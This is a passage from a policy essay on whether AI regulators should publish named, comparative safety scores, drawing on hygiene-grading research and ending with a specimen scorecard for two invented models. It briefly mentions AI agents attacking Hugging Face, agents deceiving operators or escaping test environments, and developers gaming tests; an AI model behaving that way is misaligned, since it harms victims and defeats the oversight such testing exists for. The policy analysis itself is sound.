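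But information about progress can matter for safety too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report had less reason to suspect.

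The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full assessment. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

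Byrne's request fits the Canadian approach, in which a trusted body can see what the public can't. Anthropic's reason for redacting may well be sound, since a rival that learned how to speed up its research could make the whole field move faster. But the company also benefits commercially from secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular cut. A regulator with access to the full text could make that judgment.

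A comparative table would raise this problem much less often, because a score alone reveals little about how a company trains its models. The problem arises when a regulator also publishes the evidence behind its scores. Cotra wants evaluators to publish such evidence so that companies can copy each other's safety methods. Some leakage to competitors is therefore desirable, if it helps them make their models safer rather than more powerful.

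### Would scores start a race?

Opponents also worry that a dangerous-capability score could become an advertisement, because the skills it measures are also useful for programming and defence. Oak could put its top score in a sales brochure, and Willow could respond by training its models to score higher.

Developers work hard to rank well on Chatbot Arena. They could put similar effort into scoring well on an official table of models' attack skills, especially if it listed the highest score first.

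But developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve these skills, and they can test a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale. A government score for a released model would be more useful to them as an official endorsement to quote than as new information. A score for an unreleased model could do more to encourage a race, because rivals would learn earlier that they had fallen behind.

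Alarming findings can also make companies slow down. Cotra wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. She also wrote that the incidents, together with signs of faster progress, had persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow soon. These people and companies were responding to much more than test scores, so this doesn't show that a table of test scores would have the same effect. Mowshowitz reports that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress, which could make a competitor hurry or a legislator act.

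The objection is much weaker for safeguard scores. If Oak and Willow compete to block more attacks without refusing legitimate users, publication is having the effect its supporters want.

### Defenders need warning too

Keeping a dangerous result secret also leaves potential victims unprepared. AISI's Zero Energy result, by contrast, led the National Cyber Security Centre to issue the public warning that Constantin reported. A private briefing, like the one US officials gave five banks about Mythos Preview, would not have reached most hospitals and small companies.

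The warning would have been almost as useful without OpenAI's name, because a hospital needs to know what attackers may soon be able to do, whichever company built the model. But the name lets security teams check which safeguards protect the public version, and perhaps use the same model to examine their own networks. Naming the models probably helped defenders more than criminals, since AISI published no attack instructions. It's too early to know how many organisations acted on the advice.

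The case for naming an open-weight model is stronger, because defenders need to know about a model that anyone will be able to download. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it access and directed it to attack.

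They also reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's model hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks in their tests. A criminal could have learned this by asking the model, but a small business was unlikely to test it. Publishing before the weights came out also gave Moonshot a last chance to delay the release or strengthen the model.

### Which results can carry a developer's name

A regulator can safely name developers when it publishes broad capability scores for models already on sale. It should usually wait to name an unreleased model. If that model has a new capability that poses an urgent danger, the regulator can warn the public about the capability and give the details to the organisations that most need them.

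Regulators can also name developers when publishing broad safeguard scores, but the developer of a closed model should first get a short, fixed period to make repairs. A developer that could postpone publication until it had finished would have less reason to hurry. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could publish the score and keep the method secret. Waiting achieves much less for an open-weight model already in circulation, and businesses deciding whether to use it need the information.

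Jailbreak methods, dangerous test material and detailed records of which attacks get past a model's safeguards should stay out of public reports. Removing the developer's name wouldn't make them safe to publish, since an attacker could try the same method on every model. Information about how a company trains its models or speeds up its research should normally also stay confidential, but the regulator should be able to read it and decide what the company may redact.

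## Ways to publish part of the results

A regulator that keeps jailbreak methods and trade secrets out of its reports still has to decide how to present the rest. It can publish exact scores, group them into grades, delay their release, or share some of them only with trusted bodies. Each of the last three options addresses a particular objection to comparative publication but gives readers less information.

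### Broad bands

Regulators could publish broad grades instead of exact scores. MLCommons gives AI models one of five grades, and Euro NCAP gives cars stars. Using grades addresses the objection that small differences in scores are often due to chance. If Oak's model blocks 94% of harmful requests and Willow's blocks 93%, giving both the same grade stops a newspaper from announcing a winner.

But bands hide differences within a grade and exaggerate those at the edges. Suppose the top band starts at 90%. A model that blocks 91% of harmful requests gets a higher grade than one that blocks 89%, but the same grade as one that blocks 99%, although it lets through nine times as many. If the typical error is 3 points, a model with a true rate of 91% will score below the top band more than a third of the time.

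Restaurant hygiene grades are a good test of publishing results in bands because customers see them at the door. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, after a television station filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras. Restaurants got a card for the window, with an A for inspection scores of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card with their numerical score.

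Jin and Leslie (2003) studied 13,544 restaurants in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* and found that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't vary with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Their most famous finding was that hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar illnesses fell by 20%. This suggested that kitchens really were cleaner, rather than that inspectors had simply become more generous.

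That finding hasn't held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California before the cards arrived and was already fading by then. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the rate of reported salmonella illness fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. The researchers also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

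Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions had fallen relative to California as a whole. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without evidence that illness fell, it's hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. The reanalysis also doesn't prove that grades had no effect on health. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues wrote that better-designed studies would lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

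### When almost everyone gets an A

Other cities' grades had more basic problems. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, 99.9% of graded restaurants had an A. The cutoff was 90 points, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 while only two scored 89. Some owners may have cleaned just enough to pass, but inspectors also had discretion. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that they usually gave a warning for an 89, though some colleagues would give a B.

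New York's grades varied more but predicted little about later inspections. The city adds up points for violations, and a score of 13 or fewer earns an A. Before it introduced grades in 2010, slightly more inspections resulted in a score of 14 than 13. Afterwards, 3,923 resulted in a 13 and only 1,416 in a 14. A restaurant's score explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next comparable inspection, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. Restaurants that scored in the A range had only a 37% chance of doing so again at the start of the next round.

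Ho suspected that New York's rules were too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. The rules had separate violations for rats, mice, cockroaches and flies, and 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area counted for six points while 31 counted for seven. Ho also looked at complaints to the city and internet searches for food poisoning, both crude measures, and found no health benefit. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) was more favourable. It found that restaurants complied better with the rules, but it found no significant gain in revenue for them or the city.

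An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by fixing its cutoffs and marking rules before it sees any results. It could also have two people mark the same sample of answers and publish how often they disagreed, and award a band only if the whole confidence interval clears the cutoff. With a typical error of 3 points, a model would need to score 96% for a top band that starts at 90%. If a longer test reduced the error to 1 point, the model would need 92%.

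The regulator would also have to resist pressure to make the grades easier. Louisville, Kentucky, lowered its cutoff for an A from 93 to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September. Euro NCAP, by contrast, kept making its top rating harder to earn.

### Pass or fail

A regulator could instead state only whether each model passed a threshold. This suits buyers who need a minimum standard, such as the government agencies that already choose encryption products this way. It also reveals little to attackers and gives developers no top score to advertise.

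If regulators publish only whether each model passed, buyers can't distinguish a model that barely passed from one that did extremely well. A developer that has passed has no reason to improve, and one far below the threshold gets no credit for getting closer. Buyers may also read "passed" as "safe", even though the model may have passed only one kind of test.

Naming only the failures might have more effect. San Francisco worked with the review site Yelp to post restaurants' hygiene scores online. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to better ones. An alert shown only on the pages of poor performers reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second. An AI regulator could put a warning on models with weak safeguards and leave the rest unranked.

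Retakes can make a pass almost meaningless. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, Willow's model has a true rate of 88%, and the typical error is 3 points. Willow has about a 25% chance of passing one test. If it can take three tests with fresh questions and keep the best result, its chance rises to 58%. New York's health department cited as evidence of progress that 38% of restaurants scoring in the B range on their first inspection got an A on their second. Ho pointed out that 39% of all restaurants had got an A on their first inspection, so chance alone could have produced the same result. A regulator that allows retakes should publish how many there were.

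The US government has already acted as if it had a threshold. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the government effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. But its testing rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

### Publication after repairs

A regulator could give developers a fixed period for repairs before it publishes their scores, as is common with software flaws. This delay answers the objection that publication helps attackers.

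But if the regulator published only the score after repairs, developers would have less reason to find faults themselves. Suppose Oak's model blocks 95% of harmful requests when the regulator first tests it, and Willow's blocks 60%. Willow uses the repair period to reach 95%. The regulator would then publish the same score for both companies, although Willow's customers had been using a much weaker product.

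San Diego's restaurants had this advantage because they could pay for a new inspection. Half of the graded restaurants that scored below 90 were back above that score within a week, and nearly a quarter within a day. Diners therefore rarely saw a B, and a quick clean-up doesn't show how a kitchen normally operates.

Publishing both scores with their dates would solve most of this problem. Willow would get credit for the repair, and buyers would know that it had needed one. Buyers would still learn about the flaw late, so the regulator should be able to shorten the period if criminals are already using it.

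### Safeguards in public, capability in private

Regulators could also publish a table of safeguard results that names developers, but keep their models' dangerous-capability scores confidential. This addresses the worry that criminals would use published capability scores to choose a model, or that developers would compete to raise them.

AISI and CAISI have published much more about how rival developers' models compare in attack skill than about how their safeguards compare.

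But without capability results, buyers can't tell how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a broad capability band, such as whether the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network.

Capability would also be hard to keep completely secret. If the regulator demanded stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and published which standard each had to meet, readers could work out roughly how capable each model was.

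### A full report for a few and a summary for everyone

A regulator could give full results to trusted bodies and a summary to the public, as Bowen and colleagues propose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes a related approach in which companies manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

These arrangements keep trade secrets and dangerous details from the public but let experts see them. The public cannot check the conclusions, so much depends on who writes the summary. For example, Anthropic's public report on how much AI was speeding up its research sounded more certain than the private version.

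The trusted body could write the summary itself or publish a signed statement that the company's version fairly reflects the full results. If it found a summary misleading, it would need the right to say so without the company's approval. The summary would help buyers choose between developers only if it included comparable results and named the developers.

### Making scores harder to game

The US standards agency NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Even hidden questions need replacing regularly, because developers of closed models may record them. A regulator could replace a third of the questions each quarter and publish the retired ones, except any that contain dangerous knowledge, so that outsiders could judge their quality.

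The regulator could also use the overlap between test rounds to detect cheating. Suppose a model blocks 95% of the requests reused from earlier rounds but only 80% of the new ones, while its rivals do equally well on both. The rivals' results suggest that the new requests probably aren't harder, so the developer may have trained its model on the old ones.

Testers also need to examine the version that the public uses. They could send the same 200 harmful requests to the model supplied by the developer and, through anonymous accounts, to the public one. If the supplied model refused 90% and the public one refused 70%, the gap would be about five times its standard error. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the regulator could demand that the developer explain it.

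Models change after testing, so each score should have an expiry date. The regulator should retest after any update that noticeably changes the results of a short weekly check. If developers decided which updates to report, they would be tempted to call most of them minor.

Developers should be able to see a draft, point out mistakes and publish a short reply beside their score, but they shouldn't be able to stop publication. New York allowed restaurants that were contesting a grade to display a "grade pending" sign. Almost none of those inspected in December 2011 were showing a B or C when Ho collected the data. An AI regulator could instead publish the score on schedule, mark it as disputed and correct it later if necessary.

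Appeals can also take up too much of a regulator's time. Ho found that New York's grading system had moved inspectors away from the worst-scoring restaurants to settle grades at better ones. An AI regulator could charge for retests and limit their number, so that a company just below the top band couldn't take up time that testers need for a more dangerous model. Ho also recommended releasing the detailed inspection data so that others could check how well the system worked.

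### Who should publish

A regulator with legal powers can include every major developer and keep publishing its table after a company complains. An institute such as AISI has the technical skill, but companies may end its early access to their models. Either could face political pressure to favour domestic companies or a government's allies.

Accredited private testers might be more independent of government, but less independent of the developers that pay them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh try to solve this second problem. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. They therefore want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee private auditors instead of doing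 the testing itself.

The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient auditor. An opt-in fee on the industry would pay for the system. A developer that expected a bad result might choose not to join, unless the law or its customers required an audit. The proposal would make test results more credible, but none of its four recommendations is to publish them, so publishing them side by side would take a separate decision.

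Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give government a larger role. In a committee statement released after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she said the federal government, including its national laboratories, must lead the testing of frontier models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point plan she released on 7 October. Under the plan, NIST would set safety standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance.

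Under Cantwell's plan, developers would have to tell the public about potential risks and what they were doing to reduce them. They would also have to report safety incidents, though Roll Call doesn't say whether the public would see those reports. Roll Call also doesn't mention any requirement for the government or outside testers to publish scores. The plan has no legislative text yet, and a committee aide said that penalties had not been decided.

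The aide also suggested a sensible division of work. Government experts would test whether a model could help design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Many of the outside testers' findings would be safe to publish, and other researchers could repeat the tests.

Private testing has support from several sides. Fathom, which promotes the idea, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a bipartisan federal draft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent checks. But Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) raises the question of whether there are enough qualified auditors.

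The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to publish the table and for accredited testers to do much of the testing. The regulator could compel access and assign two testers to each model. If their results differed widely, readers would know not to trust the score. Where no such regulator exists, a state testing institute could publish results for models already on sale, which it can test without the developer's help.

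### A specimen entry

Here is how a regulator might report on two invented closed models, Oak's Alder 2 and Willow's Birch 5. The regulator first tested the models on 1 February 2027 and gave both companies 30 days to make repairs. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Alder 2 (Oak) | Birch 5 (Willow) |
|---|---|---|
| Version and test date | 2.1, public version, 3 March 2027 | 5.0.3, public version, 3 March 2027 |
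| Entry expires | 3 May 2027, or after a significant update | 3 May 2027, or after a significant update |
| Safeguards setting | On, as sold, except for attack skill | On, as sold, except for attack skill |
| Harmful requests blocked | High: 94% (92–95%) | Medium: 80% (77–82%) |
| Same test before repairs | Low: 71% (68–74%) | Medium: 79% (76–81%) |
| Legitimate requests answered | Medium: 82% (79–84%) | High: 96% (95–97%) |
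| Tasks with unauthorised actions | Rare: 2% (1–5%) | Rare: 3.5% (2–7%) |
| Attack skill, safeguards off | High: completed a full simulated network attack | Medium: completed some stages |
| Withheld | Exact attack-skill score; jailbreak methods; which harmful requests still succeed | Exact attack-skill score; jailbreak methods; which harmful requests still succeed |
| Developer's reply | Oak is working to reduce refusals of legitimate requests | None |

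The testers used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 legitimate ones and 200 simulated tasks. For each kind of request, a model gets a High if the bottom of its range is at least 90% and a Medium if it is at least 70%. Alder scored 71% in February but got a Low because the bottom of its range was below 70%. Unauthorised actions are "Rare" if the top of the range is below 10%. The models' rates of unauthorised actions are in the same band, and the difference between them could easily be chance.

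The entry has no overall grade because buyers want different things. A company that runs a public chatbot might choose Alder because it blocks more harmful requests, while a security firm might prefer Birch because it refuses far fewer legitimate ones. Oak has more to lose if its safeguards fail again, because Alder is better at carrying out attacks.
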